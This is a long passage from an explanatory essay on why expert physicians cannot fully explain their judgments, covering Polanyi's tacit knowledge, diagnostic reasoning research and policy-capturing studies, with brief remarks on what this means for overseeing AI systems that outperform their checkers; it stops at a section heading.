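# Why expert physicians cannot fully explain their judgments, and what that means for AI oversight

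## What does it mean to say that an expert cannot explain a judgment?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person can use but cannot fully put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle or recognize a face. Much of clinical medicine seems to depend on it. Experienced physicians often make good judgments quickly, but their explanations of those judgments may be incomplete or wrong. This has long been accepted in medicine because physicians are held accountable largely by means other than their explanations. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made the problem urgent because software now makes the same kind of judgments, its inner workings are also hard to put into words, and on some tasks it outperforms the people who are supposed to check it.

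*Basing intubation of acutely hypoxemic patients on physiologic principles* (Laghi, Shaikh and Caccani, 2024) describes a 73-year-old man in intensive care who came to the hospital with COVID-19 and very little oxygen in his blood. His doctors had to decide whether to intubate him, that is, pass a tube into his windpipe so that a machine could take over his breathing. The tube and the machine can both do harm, but waiting can starve the brain of oxygen. By the third day he was getting a strong flow of oxygen through the nose, yet a finger clip still showed oxygen saturation (the share of the blood's hemoglobin that carries oxygen) in the low 80s, and sometimes in the 70s. Researchers have proposed intubating at readings below 92, 90, 88 or 85 percent, and his were lower than all of these. He was breathing fast, but he reported no distress and his mind was clear.

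The doctors left the tube out. The man watched television and talked with his family on his phone. He spent 38 days in the hospital, 16 of them in intensive care, then went home, and a month later he no longer needed extra oxygen.

Laghi and colleagues hold that physicians "may not be able to articulate the precise reasons" for a decision like the one to wait. They argue that a physician at the bedside takes in far more than can be put into words, and would assess the same patient very differently after hearing a junior doctor describe him over the telephone. They can still describe part of how they decide. They consider the breathing tube when such a patient becomes confused, since confusion suggests that the brain is running short of oxygen, and they also weigh blood pressure, the state of the heart and circulation, and the amount of oxygen in the blood. But they say nobody can supply a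 rule that gives a number for each item at which the tube becomes the right choice. An expert who "cannot explain" a judgment may therefore still be able to name many of the factors behind it.

### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a philosopher who had trained in medicine and made his name as a physical chemist, gave the idea its classic statement in *The Tacit Dimension*: "we can know more than we can tell". His best-known medical example, from his earlier book *Personal Knowledge* (1958), is a student learning to read chest X-rays. The student stands in a darkened room while a radiologist comments on the shadows on a screen. At first the student sees only a heart, some ribs and a few blotches, and suspects the experts of making the rest up. After some weeks of listening and looking at new cases, the student begins to see the lungs, and later the scars and signs of infection.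 The radiologist's comments make sense only once the student has learned to see what they describe.

Polanyi also told a story about a psychiatrist who showed a class a patient having a mild fit. The students argued afterwards over whether the fit was epileptic or hysterical. The psychiatrist told them it was a true epileptic seizure and added, "I cannot tell you how to recognize it". They would learn by seeing more seizures. Gelwick, in *Michael Polanyi and the Philosophy of Medicine*, traces the story to a 1960 lecture, and Jha, in *The Tacit-Explicit Connection*, quotes it at length.

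In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) explains why someone who knows a disease may be unable to say how they recognize it. He distinguishes focal awareness of what a person attends to from subsidiary awareness of what they rely on in order to attend to it. The psychiatrist attends to the seizure and relies on many small signs, much as a batter watches the ball and relies on the bat. Polanyi thinks a person cannot be aware of the same thing in both ways at once. A batter who looks at the bat misses the stroke, and a sign loses its meaning when someone focuses on it in isolation. People can say what they attend to, but they are often unsure what they are relying on, or don't know at all.

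On Polanyi's account, subsidiary awareness ranges from things a person feels vividly, as a skier feels every part of the body on a slope, to things no effort of attention will reach. Readers often mistake it for unconsciousness. A physician can therefore put some of what they rely on into words by going back and looking for it. Polanyi writes that explicit inference replaces tacit knowing to the extent that an expert turns to the particulars. The skill of putting the particulars together is hard to put into words, and a teacher can only point to them and hope that the pupil sees how they fit.

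Later writers disagree about how much tacit knowledge can be put into words. *Uncovering Tacit Knowledge*, a pilot study on how knowledge moves into practice, finds no agreed definition of the term and contrasts Polanyi with the management theorist Ikujiro Nonaka, who believes that people can articulate some of their tacit knowledge. Given what Polanyi conceded in 1962, their views seem closer than the study suggests. *In the Literature* (2008), a review in the American Medical Association's ethics journal, attributes the strongest claim about medicine to Henry and colleagues, who argue that medical decision-making cannot be made fully explicit because a physician can focus on only one category of information at a time while the rest stays tacit. That may well be true of the whole process, but it does not follow that any particular cue (a single piece of information about a case, such as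 a saturation reading or a shadow on a film) cannot be put into words.

It is ordinary to know how to do something without being able to explain it. Luchins (2012) points out in *Clinical Expertise and the Limits of Explicit Knowledge* that small children use the rules of grammar correctly long before they can state one. Clinical know-how is similarly ordinary, since experts share it and pass part of it on in training. Medical teachers still use the idea of tacit knowledge. In *Insights From Michael Polanyi*, Papadimos, Hsu and Pappada (2026) repeat that experts are often unaware of all they know when they make a diagnosis. They also admit that tacit knowledge lacks the objectivity and reproducibility on which evidence-based medicine rests.

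That admission matters because we assume success when we call something "knowledge". A cyclist proves the knowledge by staying upright, but the psychiatrist's verdict came with no such proof, and as far as we know from the story, the students simply took it on authority. Kienle and Kiene (2011) defend clinical judgment in *Clinical judgement and the medical profession*, but report that its critics see it as an irrational black box, or "a smokescreen for not having read this week's NEJM or Lancet". To an outsider, an expert who cannot explain a judgment sounds the same as a bluffer. The old man's recovery doesn't settle whether his doctors judged well either, since a bad decision can also end happily. Polanyi's account helps us understand why a sound judgment might come without an explanation, but it gives us no way to tell which unexplained judgments are sound.

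### Three different failures

People who say that experts cannot explain themselves may mean any of three things:

- The expert cannot name the cues that the judgment used.
- The expert names the wrong cues.
- The expert gives good reasons, but other things produced the judgment.

Polanyi combined the first two failures in one sentence about cycling, where he wrote that he may have no idea how he keeps his balance, or "an entirely wrong or grossly imperfect idea of it". They are separate failures, and the case of the man with COVID-19 can illustrate how each might occur without the other. The physicians in these examples are imaginary.

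Suppose the physician looks at the patient and says "not yet". When asked why, the physician can only say that he did not look like a man who needed a tube. Something in his appearance settled it, but the physician cannot say what. This is a pure case of the first failure, because the physician has neither named a wrong cue nor offered good reasons.

Now suppose a more confident physician answers at once that oxygen saturation had come up to 94 percent on a little oxygen soon after the patient arrived. This is true, but suppose the figure played no part in the judgment at the bedside, which was based on hearing the man chat easily on the phone. The physician could describe the phone call perfectly well if someone brought it up, but does not know that it decided the matter. The reason given is also a poor one, because the readings had since dropped into the 80s and 70s. This physician shows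 the second failure without the other two.

In the third case, a physician knows that the phone call was decisive but writes a different reason in the chart. Laghi and colleagues calculate that a healthy brain at rest should still get enough oxygen when arterial saturation is as low as about 68 percent. They call the calculation an oversimplification, and it fails if the patient is anemic or has a poor blood supply to the brain. With those conditions ruled out, it is a respectable argument for waiting, and the physician gives it because a colleague reading the chart will find it more persuasive than an anecdote about a phone call. The physician would still mention the call to anyone who asked for the real reason.

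The three cases call for different responses. When a physician can give no explanation, the listener at least knows to be careful. A confident wrong explanation misleads, and it can harm more than the one patient, since a junior doctor who hears it may learn to trust first-day readings. Good reasons of the third kind may do no harm, depending on what the listener wanted them for. Physicians' own word cannot settle how often they give confident wrong explanations, so researchers need experiments that compare the cues physicians say they used with the cues that affected their decisions.

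### Causes and justifications

The question "Why did you decide that?" can be a request for a causal explanation or for a justification. A causal explanation is a true account of what produced the judgment. A justification gives reasons that show the judgment to be sound, whether or not those reasons produced it.

A judgment can have an excellent justification that played no part in causing it, because its soundness depends on the facts about the patient, not on how the physician reached it. Evidence about whether the man's brain was getting enough oxygen is equally strong no matter who thinks of it or when. Similarly, someone who guesses that 17 times 23 is 391 and then works it out on paper has shown that the answer is right, even though the working did not produce the guess.

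In post-hoc rationalization, a person confuses the two questions by putting reasons together after the judgment and sincerely offering them as its cause. That sincerity separates the rationalizer from the physician who writes the calculation in the chart while remembering the phone call. Zohny's *Are 'AI doctors' becoming more transparent than human ones?* describes people who build reasons "without full awareness of the real drivers" of their decisions even while they are trying to be open about them. A rationalization is false as a causal explanation but may still be a good justification, so catching a physician in one does not show that the decision was wrong.

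The cause of a decision matters even when the justification is good. Two physicians might both leave the man without a tube, one because his mind is clear and the other because the unit is short of ventilators and he is not complaining. Both can write the same justification in the chart, and it is equally good in both charts. But if the next patient has the same readings and is quiet and confused, the first physician will intubate and the second may well not. Because a justification supports only one decision, predicting what the decision-maker will do next time requires knowing the cause or having other evidence about how that person decides, such as a long record of past cases.

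### Answering for a judgment, and catching a bad one

Accountability means arrangements under which a decision-maker must answer for decisions and can be corrected, restricted or sanctioned. Answering may involve giving reasons, but these can be justifications, and some arrangements require no reasons. Gelwick, for instance, sees Polanyi's theory as a defense of the long supervised practice that the medical profession requires before licensing. If a skill cannot be fully put into words, a written or oral examination cannot test all of it, so somebody has to watch the person work. Zohny observes that patients do not expect clinicians to have full access to their own thinking, and trust them for their training, professional norms and willingness to explain when asked. An explanation given willingly may still be a rationalization, but the patient can challenge it.

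Oversight is the ability of people to detect and correct an AI system's bad decisions. Oversight and accountability can each exist without the other. A court might penalize a company for harm that its system did to a patient, even though nobody on the ward could have spotted the error in time. A nurse might catch a system's mistake in a hospital where nobody is held responsible for the ones that staff miss.

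Oversight of this kind usually assumes that the overseer can recognize a bad decision. A senior physician reviewing a junior's cases mostly can, but the assumption weakens when an AI judges better than its overseers. Suppose a decision has only two possible answers, such as intubate or wait. When the physician and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right. If the AI is right more often overall, it must also be right in most of those disagreements, so a physician who overrules it every time they differ will make the results worse. To improve them, the physician needs some way to identify the disagreements in which the AI is wrong.

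People disagree about whether the law should require an AI to give an explanation that physicians themselves cannot give. Any explanation the AI gives will be open to the same doubt as a physician's. It may be a true account of what caused the judgment, a sound argument that had nothing to do with the cause, or neither. If explanation isn't what makes it safe to rely on an expert physician's judgment, what does, and would the same thing work for an AI that outperforms the people overseeing it?

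## How do experienced physicians reach a diagnosis?

Since the early 1970s, researchers have given three main accounts of how physicians diagnose. Physicians may test hypotheses, match the patient to a remembered outline of a disease, or notice a likeness to someone they have treated before. One physician may use all three methods, but the steps they can report depend on the method. Nearly all of this research is about diagnosis. In *Research in clinical reasoning*, a review of three decades of this work, Norman (2005) acknowledges that researchers know little about how physicians choose treatments. The doctors deciding about the breathing tube had to make that kind of choice.

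### Hypotheses that come early

Research groups at Michigan State University and McMaster University watched doctors and students interview people trained to play patients. The Michigan State participants thought aloud as they worked, while those at McMaster watched a video of the interview afterwards and tried to recall what they had been thinking. Both groups found that participants had several possible diagnoses in mind within a few minutes and spent the rest of the interview looking for evidence for or against them. Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka published the Michigan State work in 1978 as *Medical Problem Solving*.

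Elstein and Schwarz (2002) explain in *Evidence base of clinical diagnosis* that physicians use each hypothesis to predict what else they should find if it is true, then look for those findings. Physicians can report much of this reasoning. For example, a physician who suspects a heart attack can name that suspicion, say which test would help confirm or rule it out, and describe what result would change their mind.

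It is harder to say where the suspicion came from. *The Role of Illness Scripts in the Development of Medical Diagnostic Expertise* (Custers, Boshuizen and Schmidt, 1998) reports that Elstein's group found physicians had a first hypothesis as soon as the patient had stated the main complaint in about 90 percent of consultations. In 1985 Christine McGuire, a critic quoted in *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition*, doubted that these were hypotheses at all. She argued that if a diagnosis "pops" into a clinician's head within moments of meeting the patient, the clinician is probably matching patterns.

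Thinking aloud could not settle the question, because a transcript leaves out any step that people don't put into words, however naturally they talk. Sprafka (1973), in *The Effect of Hypothesis Generation and Verbalization*, did find that making people verbalize had little overall effect on how well they did.

Norman reports that students and experts followed much the same procedure. The experts produced better hypotheses, though no more of them, and the accuracy of the early hypotheses strongly predicted the final diagnosis. The experts did not seem to have a general reasoning skill, since success on one case was only weakly correlated with success on the next. The correlations were typically between 0.1 and 0.3, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. These findings limit what others can learn from an expert's account, because the steps that a physician can most easily describe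 are steps that a student also takes, and much of the expert's advantage lies in the quality of the first hypotheses.

### Illness scripts

Schmidt, Norman and Boshuizen proposed in *A Cognitive Perspective on Medical Expertise* (1990) that experienced physicians store their knowledge of each disease as an "illness script", a mental outline of how the disease typically goes. Each script has three parts. Enabling conditions are background facts that make the disease more likely, such as age, occupation and medical history. The fault is what has gone wrong in the body, and the consequences are the symptoms and signs. On this account, physicians make a diagnosis by finding the script that fits the patient.

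Medical students first learn long chains of cause and effect, which practice condenses into a few clinical terms. Schmidt and Boshuizen (1993), in *On Acquiring Expertise in Medicine*, call this encapsulation. They describe an experiment in which people at five levels of training explained a case of acute bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the heart's inner lining and valves. Fourth-year students tried to account for almost every detail. Specialists in internal medicine used a few condensed terms, such as "sepsis", and never mentioned bacteria or how they settle on a heart valve, though a full explanation of the disease requires both.

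Experts can explain these terms when asked. In another experiment, 20 people with different amounts of training thought aloud as they read 20 cards describing a patient with acute pancreatitis. They then gave a diagnosis and explained the biology behind it. Experts mentioned less biology than students while thinking aloud, but what they said overlapped with their later explanations by 56.2 percent, compared with 14.9 percent for novices. Schmidt and Boshuizen conclude that experts use biological knowledge "in a tacit way" while they diagnose. The overlap is good evidence that experts still have this knowledge, but weaker evidence that they used it during the diagnosis, because they may have based their later explanations on what they had just said aloud.

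Studies of enabling conditions, meaning background facts about the patient, are more informative. Researchers briefly showed family doctors 32 cases, each with a chart, a photograph and a complaint. Experienced doctors diagnosed almost 40 percent correctly, and beginners 27 percent. In a follow-up, the researchers sometimes withheld the chart and photograph. Without them, experienced doctors made about half as many correct diagnoses, while beginners did only slightly worse. The experienced doctors had relied heavily on background facts that the beginners hardly used.

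Yet the beginners knew most of those facts. When asked to describe a typical patient with each of several diseases, beginners mentioned 2.61 enabling conditions per patient and experienced doctors mentioned 3.07. Custers and colleagues infer that inexperienced doctors mostly lack the ability to apply this knowledge when they see a patient. They also suspect that asking for a "patient" prompted beginners to mention more of these conditions than they would otherwise have thought of, so the true gap may be wider. Even so, the result is close to Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge, because the two groups could say nearly the same things but differed in what they could do.

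A physician can therefore describe what is in a script, and can usually explain the biology when asked, but cannot report the matching of patient to script. Valente, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *‘Tell me what you know’*, still describe this step as "a largely unconscious match". They looked for traces of scripts in writing by giving Brazilian medical students five minutes to type everything they knew about heart attacks and another five for a chronic lung disease. For heart attacks, the median number of correct ideas rose from 8 in the first year to 18 in the fifth. But condensed expert terms were rare in every year, and two raters counting them in the heart attack answers agreed little better than chance. The method measured what students could state but mostly failed to detect how they condensed that knowledge. Experienced physicians might have written differently, but none took part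 in the main study.

### Likeness to an earlier patient

The third account is that physicians recognize a disease by its resemblance to earlier cases, without using an outline of the disease. A physician may recognize a rash because it looks like one on an earlier patient, much as people recognize a dog without consulting a definition, perhaps because it looks like dogs they have seen.

*Role of Specific Similarity in a Medical Diagnostic Task* (Brooks, Norman and Allen, 1991) tested whether having seen a similar case helps trainee doctors and general practitioners diagnose skin disorders. It did, and the benefit was still present two weeks later. An earlier case of the same disease that looked different helped less, so the benefit did not come merely from having the disease in mind. *The Non-Analytical Basis of Clinical Reasoning* (Norman and Brooks, 1997) estimates that likeness to a specific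 earlier case accounts for about 30 percent of diagnosis in dermatology. Skin disease is unusually easy to compare by eye, so the share could be quite different for a kidney disorder that doctors diagnose from blood tests.

Resemblance to an earlier case can also mislead people who have the right rules in front of them. Schmidt and Boshuizen describe an experiment in which first-year medical students learned written rules for six skin diseases and practiced on slides. The researchers chose some practice slides to resemble later test slides, down to irrelevant details such as the place on the body. Students got a test slide right 94 percent of the time if they had practiced on a look-alike with the same disease, but only 38 percent of the time if the look-alike had a different disease, even though they could consult the rules throughout.

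The same thing happens with electrocardiograms, which are tracings of the heart's electrical activity. Norman reports a study in which some trainee doctors first saw a tracing of a heart attack in a 55-year-old banker, while others saw the same heart attack in an 80-year-old woman. All of them then read an ambiguous tracing from a 55-year-old banker who had a different heart problem. Across such cases, accuracy fell from 46 percent to 23 percent when the new patient's age, sex and occupation matched the earlier patient's.

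A patient's job as a banker doesn't indicate which of the two heart problems he has. Norman therefore thinks the trainees could not have been examining what they were doing. This seems right, since few doctors would knowingly base their reading of a tracing on the patient's occupation. But Norman infers this from the cue's irrelevance, and a trainee might well have been able to say "he reminds me of the other banker" without realizing that the resemblance had changed the diagnosis.

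Physicians can describe the patient in front of them, and sometimes a resemblance to an earlier one, but they cannot reliably tell how much an old case is influencing their judgment of a new one. Their colleagues are not well placed to tell either. Norman and Brooks found that expert dermatologists predicted only 11 to 60 percent of the errors that other experts made. This suggests that each expert relies on different remembered patients and so makes different errors. If they all worked from the same rules, they should have been able to predict where those rules would mislead.

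### Half a second with a mammogram

Radiologists sometimes say that an X-ray looks "bad" before they have found anything wrong with it. *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* (Evans, Haygood and colleagues, 2016) tested whether such impressions are accurate. In one of its four experiments, 15 breast specialists with an average of 19 years in practice each viewed 120 mammograms of single breasts, each for half a second. A third of the breasts had a subtle abnormality, a third were normal but came from women with an abnormality in the other breast, and a third came from healthy women. After each image, the radiologist clicked the most likely location of an abnormality on a blank outline of the breast, then rated how abnormal the image had looked on a scale of 0 to 100.

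The researchers measured performance with a statistic called d′ ("d-prime"). It starts from two numbers: the hit rate, which is the share of abnormal images that the radiologist calls abnormal, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of normal images that the radiologist wrongly calls abnormal. Each is converted into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, and the second is subtracted from the first:

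d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

A radiologist with a hit rate of 72 percent and a false-alarm rate of 28 percent scores 0.58 − (−0.58), or 1.16. Someone who guesses, or who calls alternate images abnormal regardless of what they show, has equal rates and scores 0. The measure is designed so that a radiologist cannot raise the score just by being quicker to suspect cancer.

The specialists scored 1.16 on breasts with an abnormality and 0.59 on the lesion-free breast opposite an abnormal one. A score of 0.59 is equivalent to about 62 percent correct if both kinds of mistake are equally common. When they tried to click on the abnormality, they hit it no more often than chance would predict, even though they went on to rate many of those images as suspicious.

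The other experiments narrowed down what the radiologists were responding to. They could still do the task, though less well, when the two breasts came from different women, so they were not relying only on a mismatch between left and right. They did much better with images that kept only the fine detail than with images that kept only the coarse shapes. They scored 0.33 to 0.40 even on small patches, about an eighth of a breast, that contained no lesion. Their ratings were almost unrelated to breast density, a known risk factor. Non-experts had performed at chance in an earlier study. Evans and colleagues conclude that the texture of the whole breast contains a faint sign of disease, and that experts learn to detect it.

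In *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs* (2018), Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues asked whether the sign is there before the cancer can be seen. They showed 23 specialist readers 200 mammograms, again of one breast for half a second. There were 40 images of each of five kinds: normal breasts, breasts with cancer, lesion-free breasts opposite a cancer, and two kinds taken two years before a diagnosis, one with signs of cancer visible in hindsight and one with no visible signs.

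Brennan and colleagues used a different measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. The curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the reader's threshold for calling an image abnormal moves from strict to lax. The AUC is the probability that the reader gives a randomly chosen cancer image a higher score than a randomly chosen normal image, with ties counting as half. A perfect reader gets 1 and a guesser gets 0.5.

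| Images compared with normal ones | Median AUC of the 23 readers |
|---|---|
| Cancer visible | 0.813 |
| Earlier film, signs visible in hindsight | 0.648 |
| Lesion-free breast opposite a cancer | 0.642 |
| Earlier film, no visible signs | 0.555 |

The last figure has attracted the most interest, but the effect is very small. Given 100 pairs of films, each with one from a woman who would later have cancer and one from a woman who would not, the median reader would rank 55 or 56 pairs correctly, compared with 50 by chance (a d′ of about 0.2). If 3 in every 1,000 women will have cancer at their next screening, a radiologist with this ability might flag 54 percent of them and 46 percent of everyone else. That would be 460 of every 1,000 women, and the cancer rate among those flagged would be about 3.5 in 1,000 instead of 3.

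The effect is still probably real. Twenty of the 23 readers scored above 0.5, and the result held when the researchers removed the two most suspicious-looking films. They also averaged the scores of the two best readers, which gave an AUC of 0.71, and had to remove 23 of the 40 films before it dropped below chance. This second check is weaker than it sounds because they had picked those two readers for doing well on the same films. Brennan and colleagues call the signal "quite small".

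Of the studies discussed here, these come closest to showing that experts use a cue they cannot point to. But the researchers asked only for a rating and a location, and a radiologist who cannot say where something is may still be able to say that the tissue looked coarse or streaky. Half a second is also too short for the search that radiologists normally do, after which they can usually point to what worries them. Evans and colleagues say that nobody should diagnose from a first glimpse. Their results show that such a cue can sway a judgment, but not how much it contributes in an ordinary clinic or how far anyone should trust a gut feeling there.

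### How much of the work is deliberate?

Some researchers think the emphasis on recognition understates the role of reasoning. Elstein and Schwarz accept that physicians solve easy cases by pattern recognition, but argue that they have to generate and test hypotheses systematically to solve difficult ones. A case's difficulty depends on the physician. Schmidt and Boshuizen report that specialists return to reasoning about causes when a case falls outside their own field.

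Kidney medicine is the best example of physicians using basic science to reach a diagnosis. Norman describes a study of very hard cases in which expert nephrologists used far more basic science in their explanations than novices did and were much more successful. This kind of reasoning depends on how laboratory values relate to one another, so a physician can write it down and a colleague can check it. The comparison doesn't prove that the science made the experts more successful, since they know more of everything. An experiment with students learning to diagnose skin disease is better evidence on that point. Students who began with their first impression and then checked the features systematically were about 10 percent more accurate.

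Speed is a poor guide to whether a physician is using recognition or deliberation. In Norman, Brooks and colleagues (1988), *Improvement in Medical Expertise Independent of Stable Knowledge*, six dermatologists took an average of 7.7 seconds on slides they diagnosed correctly and 17.5 seconds on those they got wrong. A hard slide would make a dermatologist both slower and more likely to be wrong, whatever the method, so the difference doesn't show that recognition succeeds and deliberation fails. But as Norman, Rosenthal and colleagues (1989) argue in *The Development of Expertise in Dermatology*, the times do count against the idea that experts err mainly through haste.

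Speed also does not show that a process cannot be put into words. Norman compares the expert to someone who has memorized 14 × 14 and answers at once, but can still work it out on paper if anyone doubts the answer. A physician who makes a quick diagnosis may likewise be able to lay out the whole case for it.

But the written working for 17 times 23 can justify the answer without having produced it, and a physician who explains a quick diagnosis may be doing the same thing. Whether the features they cite came before or after the diagnosis is a question for other experiments. Slowing down does not guarantee a true account either. Brooks and colleagues had some doctors argue for alternative diagnoses before choosing one, and similar earlier cases influenced these doctors as much as they influenced doctors who gave a quick first impression.

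If experts recognize the easy cases and reason through the hard ones, they must have some way to tell which kind they are facing. A physician who mistakes a rare disease for a familiar one will never start the careful analysis that might have caught the error. In 2005 Norman listed as an unanswered question how an expert notices that a problem "does not fit the mould".

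## Do physicians know which facts drove their decisions?

A single decision cannot show which facts produced it. If a doctor prescribes a drug to a patient who has high cholesterol, diabetes and a family history of heart disease, any of the three might have been enough, and a researcher would have to ask the doctor which one mattered. With a hundred such decisions, the researcher can instead look at how the decisions change when each fact changes. Psychologists have studied physicians this way since the 1960s. The method, called policy capturing, uses regression to infer from many decisions how much weight a person gave each fact, or cue.

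### How policy capturing works

The researcher invents a large number of cases, all with the same list of cues, and varies the cues independently. In real patients risk factors tend to come together, which makes it hard to tell which of them the doctor responded to. Among the invented patients, those with diabetes are no more likely than the rest to have high cholesterol. The physician rates every case, for instance by giving the chance of prescribing a drug on a scale from 0 to 100. The researcher then finds the equation that best predicts the ratings:

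J = b0 + Σ bi·xi + e

J is the rating. Each xi is the value of one cue, and its weight bi is how many points the rating rises when that cue goes up by one unit. The starting value b0 is the predicted rating when every cue is zero, and e is the part of the rating that the equation doesn't predict. Finally, the physician says how much each cue mattered, and the researcher compares these stated weights with the ones captured in the equation.

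Suppose an imaginary doctor rates eight patients, who cover every combination of three cues:

| High cholesterol | Diabetes | Family history | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 20 |
| no | no | yes | 25 |
| no | yes | no | 45 |
| no | yes | yes | 40 |
| yes | no | no | 60 |
| yes | no | yes | 65 |
| yes | yes | no | 80 |
| yes | yes | yes | 85 |

Because the cues are balanced, each weight is the difference between two averages. The four patients with high cholesterol have an average rating of 72.5 and the other four 32.5, so cholesterol has a weight of 40. The same calculation gives 20 for diabetes and 2.5 for family history. With "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, the equation is J = 21.25 + 40 × cholesterol + 20 × diabetes + 2.5 × family history + e. Without e, it predicts 83.75 for the last patient. The doctor rated that patient 85, so e is 1.25.

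Real studies mix cues in different units, such as years of age and millimoles of cholesterol. To compare them, researchers multiply each weight by the standard deviation of its cue and divide by the standard deviation of the ratings. Here each cue has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the ratings have one of 22.5, so the standardized weights are 0.89 for cholesterol, 0.44 for diabetes and 0.06 for family history. Suppose the doctor, asked to score each cue from 0 to 10, gives cholesterol 9, diabetes 6 and family history 7. The doctor correctly ranks cholesterol first but puts family history above diabetes, even though family history moved the ratings only an eighth as much.

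### Family doctors and cholesterol drugs

In *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, Evans, Harries and colleagues (1995) found this kind of mistake in real doctors. They showed 35 general practitioners from the Plymouth area of England 130 invented patients each on a computer. Every patient had raised cholesterol and was described by 13 cues, and the correlation between any two cues was below 0.20. The doctors clicked on a line from 0 to 100 percent to show how likely they were to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug. An interviewer then asked them in which direction each cue had influenced their decisions, and how strongly on a scale from 0 to 10. These questions were about the task they had just finished, so the doctors didn't have to remember or generalize about their ordinary practice.

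Thirty-three doctors produced usable ratings and 34 gave interviews. These are the results for eight of the cues:

| Cue | Significant positive weight (of 33 doctors) | Mean captured weight | Said it made them likelier to prescribe (of 34) | Median stated weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol level | 31 | 0.38 | 34 | 9 |
| Patient's wish for treatment | 16 | 0.17 | 27 | 6 |
| Diabetes | 20 | 0.15 | 28 | 7 |
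| Signs of hardened arteries | 6 | 0.09 | 28 | 6 |
| Family history of heart disease | 7 | 0.06 | 31 | 7 |
| High blood pressure | 7 | 0.06 | 27 | 6 |
| Occupation | 3 | 0.03 | 3 | 0 |
| Personality | 2 | 0.00 | 7 | 0 |

The doctors knew that cholesterol mattered most, but they were much less accurate about the other risk factors. Thirty-one of them said that a family history of heart disease made them more likely to prescribe, but it had a significant positive weight for only seven. Twenty-eight said the same about diabetes, which had a significant positive weight for 20. The two factors had the same median score, although diabetes had, on average, more than twice the effect of family history. The patient's wish for treatment had a larger effect than either, yet its median score was lower.

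Counting only significant weights makes the contrast look starker than it is. A weight is significant only if it is too large to be a likely product of chance, and a small real weight can easily fall short. In the example with eight patients, the weight of 2.5 for family history is not significant, and the ratings are compatible with anything from about −3.5 to 8.5. In the Plymouth study, if the cues accounted for half the variation in a doctor's ratings, a standardized weight had to reach about 0.13 to be significant. Even if every doctor had given family history a weight of 0.06, only about five of the 33 would have had a significant weight. So the 26 doctors without a significant weight for family history may well have used it a little. The average weights are safer evidence. On average, the doctors thought family history had counted about as much as diabetes, but it had counted less than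 half as much.

Doctors mostly erred by overstating how much a cue had influenced them. Evans and colleagues plotted every stated weight against the captured one. Cues that doctors said they had ignored mostly had captured weights near zero. For example, 24 doctors said occupation made no difference, and it had no significant weight for 30 of the 33. Of the cues that doctors said they had used heavily, some had large captured weights, but many had weights near zero. Doctors therefore seem more believable when they say they ignored a cue than when they say they used it.

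This is only partly reassuring, because a captured weight measures a cue's steady influence over many cases. The trainees who misread a banker's electrocardiogram because they had just seen another banker's would not necessarily show any weight for occupation, since a patient's job misled them only when it matched an earlier patient's.

The doctors' policies on smoking were the oddest. Smoking raises the risk of heart disease, which is a reason to treat, but 19 doctors said they were less likely to prescribe to smokers, and 11 had significant negative weights for smoking. Some thought treating cholesterol was a waste of money while the patient still smoked, and others wanted to withhold the drug until the patient quit. Another 11 doctors said smoking made them more likely to prescribe, but only three had a significant weight in that direction. Some of these doctors may have been reporting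 what they knew about the risk from smoking rather than how they had used that knowledge in their decisions.

### Looking at a cue and using it

Evans and colleagues suggest that doctors know which risk factors matter but cannot weigh so many at once. Harries (1995) reports the Plymouth work at greater length in a doctoral thesis, *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*. On average, only about four of the 12 or 13 cues significantly influenced a doctor. That count misses cues with small weights, but doctors seem to have relied mainly on a few cues.

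Harries ran a second experiment to find out why the doctors believed they had used more cues than they had. In it, 30 of the doctors made decisions about patients whose details stayed hidden until the doctor chose to reveal them. This recorded what each doctor looked at as well as what changed the decision. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, a 2000 paper on the same experiment, reports that the doctors' ratings of each cue's influence resembled the pattern of what they had looked at but not the pattern of what they had used.

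If doctors know mainly what they attended to, the triangle makes sense. A cue that a doctor never looks at cannot affect the decision, so a report of ignoring it will usually be right. But doctors may not be able to tell whether a cue they did look at affected the decision. A doctor who claims to have considered the family history may have read it without being influenced by it.

Harries also found that the doctors' stated policies were more alike than their captured ones. This fits another possibility the thesis supports, that the doctors were partly describing a shared ideal of good practice.

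### When colleagues compare explanations

Rheumatologists, who treat diseases of the joints, seem no better at knowing how they weigh the facts. *Clinical Judgment Analysis* (Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and Joyce, 1990) reviews studies in which specialists judged the severity of patients' arthritis. In a study of 89 rheumatologists, regression equations accounted for 73 percent of the variation in their judgments. On a new set of patients, the equations accounted for 88 percent, while the rheumatologists' own descriptions of how they weighed the facts accounted for only 34 percent. In some comparisons, the weights a doctor reported using predicted that doctor's judgments no better than giving every fact the same weight.

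This matters when two doctors disagree and try to find out why. Kirwan and colleagues describe two rheumatologists who worked in the same department and looked after the same patients. When judging severity, one gave great weight to the patient's own overall assessment of the disease and the other ignored it. Because the two held similar beliefs about how they judged severity, neither could have discovered this difference by listening to the other's account.

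Another pair wanted to agree on which patients to admit to an international study. They each judged 90 written cases, and the correlation between their judgments was 0.63. They then discussed their decisions in detail for an hour and judged 30 more cases, with a correlation of 0.64. After that they saw graphs of both their captured policies, talked for another hour, and reached 0.76 on a further 60 cases. This is weak evidence that the graphs caused the improvement, because there were only two people and they had already had one discussion before seeing the graphs. But it illustrates how two experts can explain their decisions to each other at length and then agree hardly any more closely than before.

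Doctors may describe their own decisions more accurately when they can state a rule instead of a set of numbers. In a study of ear infections, one general practitioner's stated rule was to diagnose infection if the eardrum was red, or if it was dull and pink and the ear was painful. That rule scored 87 percent for fit with the doctor's diagnoses, compared with 91 percent for the rule the researchers computed. A colleague's stated rule scored 84 percent, compared with 88 percent for the computed one. Both stated rules fit well, but their small errors hid a large disagreement between the doctors. The stated rules implied that the two would agree on 80 percent of cases, while the computed rules implied only 58 percent.

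### A good prediction is not a description of thought

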